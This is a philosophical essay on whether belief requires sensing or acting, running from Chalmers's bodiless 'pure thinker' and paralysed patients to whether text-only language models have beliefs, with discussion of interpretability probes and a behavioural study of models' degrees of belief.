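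A thinker could also lack a body and still be connected with the world. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that an intelligent agent needs an environment that gives its symbols meaning, but that this environment can be digital. The paper's definition of intelligence includes learning from experience, and a pure thinker could learn only from its own thoughts. It might therefore not be intelligent by this definition but still have beliefs about prime numbers.

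### What a pure thinker could think about

A pure thinker could prove that there are infinitely many primes. Chalmers also sees no obstacle to its thinking "I think, therefore I am" or having concepts such as object, cause, law and truth. It could use these concepts to hypothesize about the outside world, for example that another thinker exists or that certain laws relate certain unknown quantities. If it can introspect, it could look for patterns in its own thoughts and develop a small science to explain them.

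He calls such beings largely "structuralist" thinkers, because they can grasp how things outside their own minds are related but not what those things are like. A pure thinker might work out a mathematical description of the colours, but it would not fully understand red. It would be like Mary, an imaginary scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. It would also not fully understand pain, loudness, or bodily actions such as walking and dancing, though it would understand judging and deciding from its own case. It could understand space as mathematicians describe it, but perhaps not as people perceive it. Time may be easier for it to understand, since it could notice one thought following another.

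A pure thinker could not think about Barack Obama or water, except under a description such as "whatever is causing this thought". So it could not believe that it is raining, at least not in the way the man at the window does. But it could still have beliefs about prime numbers, and theories of belief are supposed to apply to those too, so it would be a counterexample to a theory that requires every believer to act. The philosopher Catherine Wilson wrote that souls without bodies would be "numb and inert", and Chalmers agrees that being a pure thinker would not be much fun.

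### Adding language

A pure thinker could fill some of these gaps by being told things. Chalmers therefore describes a pure thinker/talker, which also understands and produces language. It doesn't see or hear words but receives them in digital form or by something like telepathy. After enough sentences such as "Obama is from Hawaii", it could think about Obama himself, as people think about someone they have only read about. The name connects it to him through a chain of speakers that leads back to people who knew him. It could also rely on a speaker's pointing to think about someone it can't see. If the speaker says "That person is hungry", it can ask what that person would like to eat. It still could not fully understand red or dancing.

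Putnam, by contrast, denied that a machine that only exchanged sentences could talk about apples, even though its programmers had seen some. Unlike that machine, the thinker/talker understands language by definition, so it lacks only a connection with apples. Testimony can often provide such a connection, which is how people today can think about Cleopatra. Putnam could reply that these people connect many of their other words to the world through their senses. It is harder to judge whether a thinker/talker could get all its connections to the world from testimony.

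Being able to listen matters more for thinking about Obama than being able to talk. A being that received testimony but could never answer would be connected to him by the same chain of speakers as a thinker/talker. It would be like a Weather Watcher that receives news instead of observing the weather. It would also be a better test than a thinker/talker of whether belief needs action, because a thinker/talker can ask for things and tell people what it believes, as the ALS patient did by spelling. Whether any actual language model is a thinker/talker is a separate question.

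### From sensing to acting

Chalmers says that his arguments would work just as well if he had stated the thesis he attacks in terms of "sensorimotor capacities", so that it covered philosophers who ground thought in action. He is right as a matter of logic, because a being that thinks but can neither sense nor act is a counterexample to the claim that thinking requires sensing, to the claim that it requires acting, and to the claim that it requires one or the other. If nothing of its kind can act, it is also a counterexample to the typical-kind requirement.

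The problem is the premise that such a being is conceivable. Few philosophers hold that "thinks" means, even in part, "has been able to sense". Empiricists more often offer a theory about what concepts are made of, and it is fair to ask them for evidence of a hidden essence. But philosophers who define belief by action are making a claim about the concept of belief itself. On Stalnaker's definition, a believer with no disposition to act is a contradiction, like a married bachelor, so anyone who accepts the definition will deny that a pure thinker with beliefs is conceivable. The point about schminking doesn't help either, because a being schminks if it meets every condition that belongs to the concept of thinking, and these philosophers say that for belief one of those conditions is a readiness to act.

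Arithmetic is a good subject on which to challenge people who define belief by action, because Stalnaker's definition has trouble with it even in ordinary people. The definition identifies a belief by the situations in which acting on it would succeed. Seven and eleven are prime in every possible situation, so the definition can't distinguish believing that seven is prime from believing that eleven is. This is a reason to doubt the definition, but it has no bearing on whether thinkers that neither sense nor act are conceivable.

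The contrast between sensing and acting is less sharp for functionalists, who usually include perception among the typical causes of belief. A functionalist who dropped behaviour from the definition of belief to accommodate the Weather Watchers would also have to drop perception to accommodate a pure thinker, which would leave little except reasoning. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses theories on which the use of a state helps to determine what it is about. Some of these theories define use as guiding action, others as taking part in inferences. A pure thinker's states can take part in inferences, but the only acts they could guide are mental ones.

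In mathematics this may be enough to distinguish belief from other states. To prove that there is no largest prime, a pure thinker can suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. It then drops the supposition, but keeps the conclusion and relies on it in later proofs. So its belief and its supposition play different roles, although neither involves perception or movement. The difference is much less clear for the thought that another thinker exists. If the pure thinker can't introspect, it will never have evidence for or against this, and there may be no real difference between believing it and just entertaining it.

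Chalmers also makes his task easier by using judging as his main example of thinking. A judgement occurs in the mind at a particular time, whereas a belief can persist during sleep. A dispositionalist could therefore accept that a pure thinker makes judgements but deny that it has beliefs. This would be an odd position for Schwitzgebel. Suppose a pure thinker judges that there is no largest prime whenever the question comes up, and would be surprised by a proof that there is one. It fits the stereotype for believing this well, because the belief has little to do with behaviour in anyone.

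So the arguments also apply to the view that action is the hidden basis of thought, but they beg the question against philosophers who make action part of the definition of belief. The paralysed patients and the Weather Watchers are better evidence against those philosophers, but these thinkers could all sense. Belief might survive the loss of either sensation or action but not of both.

### No human example

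Chalmers knows of no human being who has lacked every sense since birth. He thinks it very likely that such a person would never develop the ability to think, at least with today's medicine. Helen Keller, whom people sometimes mention, lost her sight and hearing after birth and could still touch, taste and smell. *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* holds that sensory input seems vital for a normal human brain to form. It concludes that a brain revived after death is more likely to be conscious than an organoid, a piece of brain tissue grown in a laboratory, because the revived brain developed with senses.

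Surgically isolated hemispheres are the nearest real case, though most of them received sensory signals for years before the operation. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, scanned 26 people after hemispherotomy. In the eight whose isolated hemisphere was intact enough to analyse, they looked for the default-mode network, a set of brain regions that becomes more active when people remember or daydream. As a group, these hemispheres still showed the network's main connections. One of the eight had surgery before the age of one and was scanned at 16, but the team did not report that person's result separately. Bauer and colleagues regard the network as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. The sleep-like waves that Colombo and colleagues recorded count against awareness.

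Even if human beings can't learn to think without senses, sensing may only help cause thought rather than be part of it. Adams and Aizawa made the same point about movement and perception. A growing brain also needs oxygen, but nobody concludes that oxygen is part of what a belief is. The lack of a human example therefore doesn't refute Chalmers, who is concerned with all possible thinkers, but it leaves his case with less support than Strawson's. Real people who could think but not move make the Weather Watchers more believable, while the case for pure thinkers rests almost entirely on the fact that we seem able to conceive of them. Sensing also seems to matter more than moving for human development. Children with spinal muscular atrophy who could barely move learned grammar and solved pattern puzzles, and it is hard to imagine a child who could barely sense anything doing the same.

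## Text-only language models

A language model that takes in and produces only text, with no camera, body or outside tools, is the closest real counterpart to Chalmers's thinker/talker, though philosophers disagree about whether language models understand or believe anything. Text-only models are an extreme case, since the leading systems of 2026 also take in images and use tools such as web browsers and code editors.

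### How a text-only model works

At its core, a language model turns a piece of text into a set of probabilities for what comes next. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how this works in a transformer, the type of network behind most current models:

1. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers.
2. The network passes these lists through many layers. In each layer, the list for a token changes in light of the tokens before it, so the list for "sat" can come to carry the information that a cat is doing the sitting.
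3. From the final list for the last token, the network calculates a probability for every possible next token. After "the cat sat on the", "mat" gets a much higher probability than "aardvark".
4. To generate text, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the end, and runs the network again.

To train the network to predict, engineers feed it the beginning of an existing text, compare its probabilities with the token that comes next, and adjust its internal settings, called weights, to make that token more probable. They repeat this over vast amounts of text. A model with only this training is good at continuing text but not very good at conversation. It may well follow a question with another question instead of answering it.

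Most chatbots have had further training on their own outputs, called reward training. The model writes responses, people or other AI systems rate them, and engineers adjust the weights to make highly rated kinds of response more likely. The weights then usually stay fixed while people use the model.

### The argument from paralysis

Paralysed people seem to offer some help to anyone who thinks these models might have beliefs. The argument runs like this:

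1. Some paralysed people have beliefs although they cannot act.
2. So being unable to act does not rule out having beliefs.
3. A text-only model cannot act.
4. So its inability to act does not rule out its having beliefs.

This removes one objection to saying that the models believe things, but it doesn't show that they do, since a paving stone can't act either. We think the man at the window believes that it is raining because he hears the rain, draws conclusions from it and would be surprised by a dry street. The argument provides no such evidence about models.

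The patients show only that belief doesn't require a present ability to act, because all of them had acted in the past and belong to a species whose members act. Someone who thinks belief requires a past ability to act can agree that the patients have beliefs and still deny that a machine which has never acted has any. The Weather Watchers would be a counterexample to this view, but only if we share Strawson's intuition about them.

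The main reply to the argument is that the patient acted for years and still tries to act, though his attempts have no effect, while the model has no such past and attempts nothing. On this view, the patient is like a fragile glass protected by packing, because he still has a disposition to act that paralysis blocks, and the model is like a steel cup because it lacks the disposition altogether.

### Whether training is a history of acting

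The probabilities a model assigns during prediction training don't affect the text it receives next, because that text is already written. In this respect the model is like Held and Hein's passenger kittens, or a Weather Watcher, whose expectations don't affect the weather. The model does learn from its errors, so it has a history of learning by observation, but not of acting. That history might satisfy someone who thinks belief requires past contact with the world or past learning.

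In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) reports a more generous suggestion from the philosopher Anna Strasser. Daniel Dennett called animals that learn by trial and error "Skinnerian creatures", and those with responses fixed by evolution "Darwinian creatures". Strasser suggests that a model might count as Skinnerian while it is being trained to predict text, but that it is Darwinian again, with "frozen intelligence", by the time people chat with it.

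Trial and error seems a better description of reward training. A rat gets food because it pressed the lever, and a model gets a high rating because of the response it produced. The model's earlier words also affect its later ones, since each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose a state inside the network indicates that a user has made a false claim, and training strengthens the link between this state and a polite correction because raters like such corrections. The state has then gained control over an output because of what it indicates, which is close to what Dretske requires of the jay that learns to avoid poisonous butterflies. But raters can only reward what they notice and approve of. The state might instead indicate that people would disapprove of the claim, and its function would then be to indicate likely disapproval rather than falsehood.

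Millikan required a history because of selection, not action, so even training on prediction may meet her requirement. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a kind of selection, because weights that reduce errors persist, much as traits that help an animal survive do. They doubt it matters that mutations are random while engineers adjust weights in the direction that reduces error. Either process makes it meaningful to say that something is working normally or abnormally.

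A critic can object that training selects for predicting words, not for representing the world. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be a good way to predict words, since some grasp of physics would help a model predict a physics textbook. This reply is fair, because natural selection also favours true beliefs for helping animals survive and reproduce, not for their own sake.

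It also matters which thing is said to have the beliefs. If it is the trained network, then reward training is part of its own past. But Frankish mentions that each chat session might involve a separate, short-lived agent. That agent would not have existed during training, so training would be more like the evolution of its ancestors than like its own childhood. It would have no past of its own until it had produced its first reply, though it would belong to a kind whose members regularly produce replies.

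The point about history therefore works well against a model trained only to predict, but it works against a model trained with rewards only if producing text does not count as acting.

### Whether a model has blocked attempts

When a paralysed man tries to lift his hand, his brain prepares the movement and sends the command, and he notices that his hand hasn't moved. It is hard to find equivalents of all three steps in a text-only model.

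Suppose the network assigns a high probability to "mat" but no program picks a token, so no text appears. This is not a failed attempt to produce text, because the network only calculates probabilities.

Software that withholds a chatbot's finished reply is more like curare, since it blocks the output at the last stage. But the network receives no sign of this unless the software adds one to the text. If the software did, and the model then rephrased its reply, this would look rather like a second try after a frustrated attempt. The model would be producing text again, though, so it would no longer resemble a person who can't act.

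Planning may be the best candidate for a state that a text-only model can have without acting on it. Goldstein and Levinstein describe research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, which found that when the model writes poetry, internal features for a rhyming word become active before it writes the line that ends with that word. If someone stopped the model halfway through the line, it would have prepared for a word it never wrote.

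According to Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, the philosopher Williams concludes that states like these are, at most, intentions in a different sense from ours. One reason is that a model on course to produce "hat" is still influenced by the alternative "cat", whereas an intention normally settles what someone will do. Friedman and Duede point out that people also keep a plan B in mind and may carry out plan A in a way that keeps plan B possible.

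Even if these states are intentions, paralysis is a poor comparison. The man at the window keeps trying to get up and is frustrated when he can't, but nothing is happening in a network that someone has stopped halfway through a line. The stopped network is more like Strawson's man in dreamless sleep than like a patient lying awake.

This half of the reply looks right, but it is weaker than it first appears. Blocked attempts matter in paralysis because they are evidence that the patient still has a readiness to act that they can't show. A chatbot doesn't need hidden dispositions, because its dispositions to produce text show every time someone uses it.

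### Whether producing text is acting

This suggests an objection to the argument from paralysis, which assumes that a model cannot act. A chatbot answers questions, writes letters and plays games. If these are actions, the model meets even the requirement that a believer be able to act now, and those who think it has beliefs don't need to appeal to paralysed patients.

Goldstein and Levinstein favour this view. They observe that much human action now takes place in text, and they imagine a person who can act only through text. They see no reason why such a person couldn't have beliefs and desires. They also cite experiments with economic games, including the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. A version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3 tended to offer more as the proposer after playing the responder. The version based on GPT-4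 made the same offers either way, but asked for less as the responder after playing the proposer.

Bauby and the ALS patient with the implant came close to being this imaginary person, and they certainly had beliefs. But they also heard, felt pain and remembered life before paralysis, and we naturally suppose that the imaginary person has some experiences too. The example shows that someone who can only produce text can still have beliefs, but not that producing the right text is enough to have them.

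It is harder to decide whether a chatbot's text is action in the required sense. The ALS patient's request for a beer counted as an action, though no muscle moved, because he wanted a beer and believed that spelling out the word would get him one. To show in the same way that a chatbot acts, we would first have to show that it has beliefs and desires. So its text is not independent evidence that it passes an action test for belief.

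An interpretationist can avoid this circle by attributing beliefs, desires and actions together, as the best explanation of everything the system does. This works only if the explanation is good, which critics doubt for several reasons.

### Sharing a world

Murray Shanahan, a cognitive roboticist, is more cautious about the word "belief". Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, distinguishes the bare network, which only calculates probabilities, from a chatbot built around it. He finds it misleading to speak of the beliefs of "a completely passive entity", because we ordinarily apply the word to living, active creatures. A chatbot does something, so it is closer to those ordinary cases, and Shanahan does not object to saying casually that ChatGPT "thinks" someone wrote a certain paper.

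Shanahan still wouldn't say that a chatbot has beliefs in the full sense of the word. In his example, a person can find out whether a pot is full of water by going over and looking in, but a simple chatbot can't. He thinks the word "belief" originally belongs to situations like this, in which people find something out by engaging with the world and then adjust what they say and do. In his view, the word becomes steadily more appropriate for models that take in images, then for those that use tools, and then for those that control a robot or a character in a simulated world. He means this as a claim about how to use the word, and he rejects the interpretation that he had shown models can't have beliefs because they are "just" predictors.

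Bauby couldn't have walked over to the pot either, but he could have looked at it from his bed or asked a visitor to check. A chatbot can also ask its user to check, though it gets only words back.

Shanahan argued in an earlier paper that a system has beliefs about our world only if it can update them in light of evidence from that world. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) reply that words alone can provide this evidence, because being told something is a way of encountering a new fact. They told ChatGPT that a bag held 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and that they had drawn a marble at random. ChatGPT put the chance that the marble was red at 99.9%. When they added that the marble was small, it revised this to zero. They also point out that many people cannot walk, speak aloud or handle objects but still think.

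The marble example is good evidence that a model can revise its conclusions. This matters because Grace Helton has argued that a state is a belief only if its owner can change it in response to strong evidence, and a network with fixed weights might seem unable to do this. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can change its mind within a conversation, even if it keeps nothing afterwards.

Bauby's example is a weaker answer to Shanahan's point about the pot. When a visitor tells Bauby that the pot is full, he understands this partly because he has seen and lifted full pots, whereas a text-only model has only had descriptions of them. Goldstein and Levinstein think this indirect contact may be enough, because pots cause people to write about pots, and the writing shapes the model. They add that a barometer represents a coming storm even though the storm doesn't cause the reading, since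 falling air pressure causes both. The model's connection to pots may well be good enough for a state to represent a pot, but the state might still not be a belief.

### Many beliefs and one desire

To give the models every benefit of the doubt, Frankish adopts Dennett's interpretationism, which doesn't require a believer to have any particular inner structure. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac got married, whether he was in Rome that day, where the bride was, and which town a fan should visit to see the place. The answers were consistent, and Frankish thinks one could have predicted them only by attributing to the model the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv, Ukraine. In another trial the model said Paris, but Frankish still concludes that it has millions of beliefs.

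Frankish is much less willing to attribute desires than beliefs to language models. People inform, warn and advise one another because they are social animals with needs, and he sees no needs in a language model that communication could serve. He compares it to a chess computer, which we can predict by supposing that it wants to play chess, without supposing that it enjoys the game. A chatbot, he suggests, wants only to play the "chat game", in which a player receives text from an unknown source and replies cooperatively by the standards of human conversation. It makes moves in this game but does not assert or advise anything. He calls such models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs but almost no desires.

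A Weather Watcher cares a good deal about the weather and can do nothing about it. A chatbot is nearly the reverse, since it can do a great deal but, on Frankish's view, cares about only one thing. That may be enough for Stalnaker's definition, which requires a believer to have desires but doesn't say how many. The chatbot's belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv would then be a disposition to give replies that would be good moves if he was.

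But the model would make the same replies if it believed only that the sentence "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" is a good move. Frankish suspects that these are two descriptions of the same pattern. In people, we can usually tell the two beliefs apart by how they act. A man who believes that it is raining takes an umbrella, while one who believes only that "it is raining" is the right thing to say has no reason to. A text-only model does nothing outside the conversation that could settle which description is better.

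Frankish may also be too quick to limit the model to one desire. He derives desires from biological needs and treats reward training as a way of making the model better at the chat game. But if reward training counts as a history of acting, it might also give the model other goals. Goldstein and Levinstein mention pleasing the user as a possible example.

### Starting from the conversation

Cappelen and Dever think philosophers have overcomplicated the question of whether language models have mental states. They start from the observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions. They argue that something that answers questions well generally knows the answers, something that knows things has beliefs, and something that acts generally has goals. They conclude that ChatGPT has a full set of mental states, including desires and intentions. They treat answers as strong evidence of belief,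 not as what belief consists in, just as finding a man standing over a corpse with a knife is strong evidence that he committed murder, although he might be innocent.

Cappelen and Dever's argument relies on people being very good at detecting minds. They say that we almost never mistake a mindless thing for a thinker or a thinker for a mindless thing. The medical record, including Tavalaro's years as "the vegetable", casts doubt on this, because people evidently overlook minds when the usual signs are missing. People could also see a mind where there is none if the usual signs are present for an unusual reason. A network trained to continue human writing will produce many of these signs whether or not it has beliefs.

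Cappelen and Dever can fairly ask critics to say exactly what language models lack. They consider eight suggestions, including bodies, pleasure and contact with the world, and in most cases reply that the model has the feature or doesn't need it.

A critic also needs another way to explain the answers. A popular suggestion is that a language model is like a library or a photocopier, passing on what people have written without believing any of it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view bibliotechnism and defend it up to a point. A photocopy of a Shakespeare biography refers to Shakespeare because someone wrote the original about him. Lederman and Mahowald argue that even a new sentence from a model can get its meaning in a similar way, since the model takes both the words and the patterns that make sentences intelligible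 from human writing.

New names are harder to explain. If a model writes a story and makes up a title for it, the title seems to refer to that story, but the reference can't have come from the training data, because nobody there used the title that way. An easy explanation would be that the model intended the title to refer to the story, and an interpretationist can accept this without supposing that the model is conscious. This is some evidence that the model has beliefs and intentions, but it will persuade only people who already think that a model has them if attributing them to it gives a good explanation.

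### Instability and the sixteen questions

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. Slightly rewording a question can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing any goal. In reply, they suggest that each conversation might involve a different agent with its own beliefs, or that a model with stable beliefs and goals might sometimes say things it doesn't believe.

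How much instability matters depends on the theory of belief. For an interpretationist, erratic behaviour is direct evidence against beliefs and desires. It is a problem for a representationalist too, because an inner state that guides behaviour under one wording but not another may not function as a belief should. But Goldstein and Levinstein think the representationalist's question will be easier to settle, since researchers can inspect everything inside a model. They consider the evidence for inner representations strong, but think it is inconclusive whether models are disposed to act in the required way.

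Smolin and Wilder (2026) provide better evidence about behaviour in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains, with every question and answer in text. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

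For each case, Smolin and Wilder asked a model for 16 different responses. In three, the model estimated how likely something was, by giving a number, choosing one of five ranges, or choosing one of five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. For one of these, they simply asked for a decision. For four, they told the model how probable the disease had to be before it should recommend screening. For another four, they told it how bad the two possible mistakes were relative to each other. For the remaining four, they offered it a bet.

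They matched the decisions so that a consistent agent would treat them alike. Suppose a bet wins *r* points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. If the probability of disease is *p*, the bet is worth taking on average when *pr* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 1/(*r* + 1). A bet that wins two points is therefore worth taking when the probability is above a third. A consistent agent should make the same choice if told to screen at a probability of a third or more, or if told that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one.

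Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 responses to a case by a single number *z* between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no decision they assumed that

log-odds of choosing yes = *a* + *b* × log-odds of *z*,

where the log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and *b* is positive. The constants *a* and *b* can differ between decisions but not between cases. A higher degree of belief therefore always makes "yes" more likely, and the model is equally likely to say yes or no when the log-odds of *z* equals −*a*/*b*. Because the formula is so restrictive, a model that answered each question on a different basis would fit it badly.

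They estimated the constants from one set of cases and tested the method on others. From a model's three estimates for a new case, they inferred *z* and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also used the decisions to predict the estimates. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the responses. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Using two numbers instead of one, or a more flexible formula, made no noticeable difference.

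For the best models, the predictions stayed accurate on a domain or type of decision that Smolin and Wilder had not used to estimate the constants. Weaker models often required a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. This difference was largely absent in the strongest model they examined closely. The instability that worried Goldstein and Levinstein therefore seems to shrink as models improve, at least across different versions of the same decision.

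A model's degree of belief seems to form partly during a conversation. With two of the models, Smolin and Wilder generated five separate passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability five times after each passage. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which passage preceded them. Answers given after one passage still helped to predict those given after another, so conversations with the same model had something in common. These results give some support both to treating the network as the believer and to treating a single conversation as the believer.

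Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. A hospital's risk formula could also produce 16 consistent outputs from one number, and few people would say that the formula believes the patient is ill. An interpretationist can answer that we can explain the formula without beliefs and that it covers only one disease, whereas a single language model also judges werewolves and experiments. But a dispositionalist like Schwitzgebel would want to know about surprise and other feelings, which the study didn't test. The decisions were also one-off choices with no consequences, since nobody got screened and no bet paid out. The results are good evidence that capable models pass an interpretationist's test in this limited setting, but they barely change the case for or against the models having beliefs under other theories.

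### Why inner evidence needs behaviour

A representationalist might try to avoid the argument about behaviour by looking inside the models. The best-known study of this kind used Othello-GPT, a small network that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without any rules or pictures of the board. They then trained a probe, a separate program that reads a network's internal activity, to guess whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. When the researchers altered the activity that seemed to stand for a square, the network's next moves changed to suit the altered board. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as good evidence that the network represents the board and uses the representation, though they mention later research suggesting that it relies partly on a collection of shortcuts.

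People represent what they imagine or fear as well as what they believe, so a model may represent something without believing it. Researchers have therefore looked for internal activity that distinguishes statements a model treats as true from those it treats as false. Some early probes for this activity failed when the statements contained "not". Later probes did better, but Friedman and Duede report that there is still no consensus about whether the probes have found beliefs.

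Friedman and Duede argue that probes alone can't show whether a language model believes a claim or only accepts it. A barrister may accept her client's story for the purposes of a trial without believing it. During the trial, her acceptance guides what she says and fits with her other claims, much as a belief would. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the circumstances, because acceptance varies with the stakes, whereas belief responds to evidence and stays much the same from one context to another. Researchers who use a probe to find a "true" label inside a network can't tell whether it marks belief or acceptance unless they also vary the stakes and the evidence and watch what the model does.

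Smolin and Wilder did part of this when they varied the payoffs. A single degree of belief still explained the choices of the most capable models, as we would expect of belief but not of acceptance. Friedman and Duede also describe a study by Geng and colleagues in which models changed their stated views after debating or reading about an issue, and then made different choices, for instance between disposable and reusable cutlery. Friedman and Duede would rather study such behaviour directly than decide whether to call the states behind it beliefs.

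They draw a parallel with neuroscience, where researchers worked out how weakly electric fish process signals from their prey only after watching the fish hunt. Evidence from inside an unresponsive patient's brain likewise depends on the behaviour of the healthy volunteers in the scanner studies. Evidence from inside a language model depends on the text that the same model or similar ones produce, so a kind of model that had never produced any output would be far harder to interpret than a patient who can no longer respond.
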